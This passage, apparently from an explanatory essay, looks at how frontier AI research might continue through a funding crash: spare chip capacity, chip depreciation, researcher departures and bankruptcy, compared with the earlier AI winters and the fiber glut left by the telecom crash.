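Chips outside the labs could add more. The five largest labs were using between 38% and half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the other four divided their compute between research and other uses as OpenAI did, the five labs' research took up about a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute. Switching every AI chip in the world to frontier research would therefore increase research compute only four- or fivefold, equivalent to about a year of progress at the same rate.

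Some of those chips would be too scattered for a final training run, but most research compute goes to other work. For example, generating attempts for reinforcement learning is similar to serving customers. AI agents that write code and run experiments also use ordinary inference chips, so a lab with few customers could use more of its chips to run agents for its own research.

If many chips sat idle, the price of renting them would fall. Operating a gigawatt of chips costs about 7% of what OpenAI paid to rent one in 2025, so an owner with no better offer would gain by renting them out at any price above the operating cost. If prices fell by half, a lab that lost half its research budget could still rent as many chips as before.

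Existing labs might not benefit much from cheaper chips in a glut, because they have promised to pay the old prices for years. A lab with Anthropic's commitments would have to renegotiate them before it could pay less. A new company with a little cash and no contracts could rent chips cheaply straight away, and might hire researchers from struggling labs.

### What would wear out or leave

These reserves would last a few years at most. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, a new chip provides 2.7 times as much compute per dollar as a three-year-old chip and 5.4 times as much as a five-year-old one. A lab that stopped buying chips would miss these gains and gradually lose its existing chips.

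If a sixth of an AI developer's chips wore out every year and it replaced none of them, its effective compute would still grow 2.5 times a year as long as algorithmic efficiency kept tripling annually. Under flat spending, it would grow 4.2 times a year. But if efficiency gains depended entirely on experiments, which need compute, progress would eventually slow almost to a halt.

Chips might also improve more slowly. AI is now the main business of companies such as Nvidia, whose profits pay for the next generation of chips. If those profits collapsed, chip makers would probably spend less on new designs, and their suppliers would build fewer advanced factories. The 1.4 in the formula would fall too, though perhaps not for several years, because chip makers have already designed the next few generations.

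Paying for power is a smaller problem for a solvent lab, because running chips costs far less than buying them. But older chips use more electricity for each operation, so where power is scarce, a data center owner may prefer to turn them off and give their electricity to newer ones.

Researchers might leave before the chips wore out. Labs pay them partly in shares, so their pay would fall with the share price. Those who left would take a lot of unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments had failed and why. The field would lose little if they joined a better-funded lab, but if every lab were cutting back, many would have nowhere similar to go.

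A bankrupt lab might stop most of its research even if its computers kept running. Under American bankruptcy law, a company needs a court's permission for spending outside its ordinary business, and creditors usually prefer a sale to experiments that might pay off years later. A buyer could keep serving customers with the existing models without training new ones.

If one lab failed, frontier progress would slow less than the fall in total spending would suggest. Several labs run similar experiments in secret, so some of their spending pays for duplicate work. If two of five labs failed and the others rented the failed labs' chips, total spending could fall sharply while the largest remaining lab had more compute than before.

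### The AI winters

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in periods known as *AI winters*. By 1966, American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation. A government committee then reported that the technology was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding ended. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI at all but a few universities. The American defense research agency DARPA also became more demanding, and in the mid-1970s it stopped funding a speech-recognition program that had brought Carnegie Mellon University about $3 million a year.

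Research continued on a smaller scale. In the 1970s, researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed the programming language Prolog, and a team at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics by applying hundreds of rules. Programs like MYCIN, known as expert systems, became the basis of a commercial boom in the 1980s.

That boom ended in the second AI winter. Companies had bought expensive computers designed to run the AI language Lisp, but ordinary workstations caught up, and the market for the specialized machines collapsed in 1987. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government program to build computers for AI, ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

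Some of the field's most important work dates from those years. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the method labs still use to adjust a model during training. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Neither project needed much computing by modern standards.

Computer chess provides a rough measure of capability across both AI winters. In 1967, a leading program played at about 1,500 on the standard rating scale, the level of an average club player. Programs reached about 2,000 in the late 1970s and 2,250 in 1983. In 1988, Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and in 1997 its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. Chess programs improved steadily because computers got faster and cheaper regardless of AI funding. They also had patient backers, including Bell Labs, which built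 the 1983 program, and IBM, which paid for Deep Blue.

The AI winters are therefore good evidence that ideas can survive a shortage of money, but the comparison with today is weak in other ways. In the 1980s, a professor with a workstation could do leading research, whereas a frontier lab's experiments now cost billions of dollars a year. Researchers during the winters also benefited from computers that kept improving because businesses and households wanted them for other purposes. Improvements in AI chips now depend mostly on AI spending, so a crash could slow them.

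Other differences make a long winter less likely this time. Governments paid for most early AI research and withdrew when its methods disappointed them. In the 1970s, AI had almost no sales to replace that money. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had customers paying about $108 billion a year, and the companies' models were still improving quickly. If adoption merely stayed narrow, those customers could keep funding a smaller research program.

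### Fiber after the telecom crash

The telecom crash left behind equipment that later companies could use cheaply. By most estimates, only a few percent of the new fiber carried traffic in 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt that year with about $12 billion of debt. In 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million. Winstar, Lucent's bankrupt customer, sold most of its business for $42.5 million.

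Investors lost their money, but the cables were as useful as before, and internet traffic kept growing. The buyers had paid so little that they could charge low prices for capacity, which helped online video and cloud computing spread later in the decade.

AI chips wouldn't keep their value nearly as well as fiber-optic cable. Buried fiber can last for decades, and its owner can multiply its capacity by replacing the electronics at each end. Chips are more like those electronics, while a data center's building and power connection, which account for roughly a quarter of its cost, are more like the fiber. If demand took ten years to arrive, a new owner could still use the building and power connection but would have to buy new chips.

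Research also recovered less well than the networks. Lucent's Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor, shrank after the crash as Lucent cut costs. By 2008 internet traffic was many times its 2001 level, but that year the lab's new owner, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics research there.
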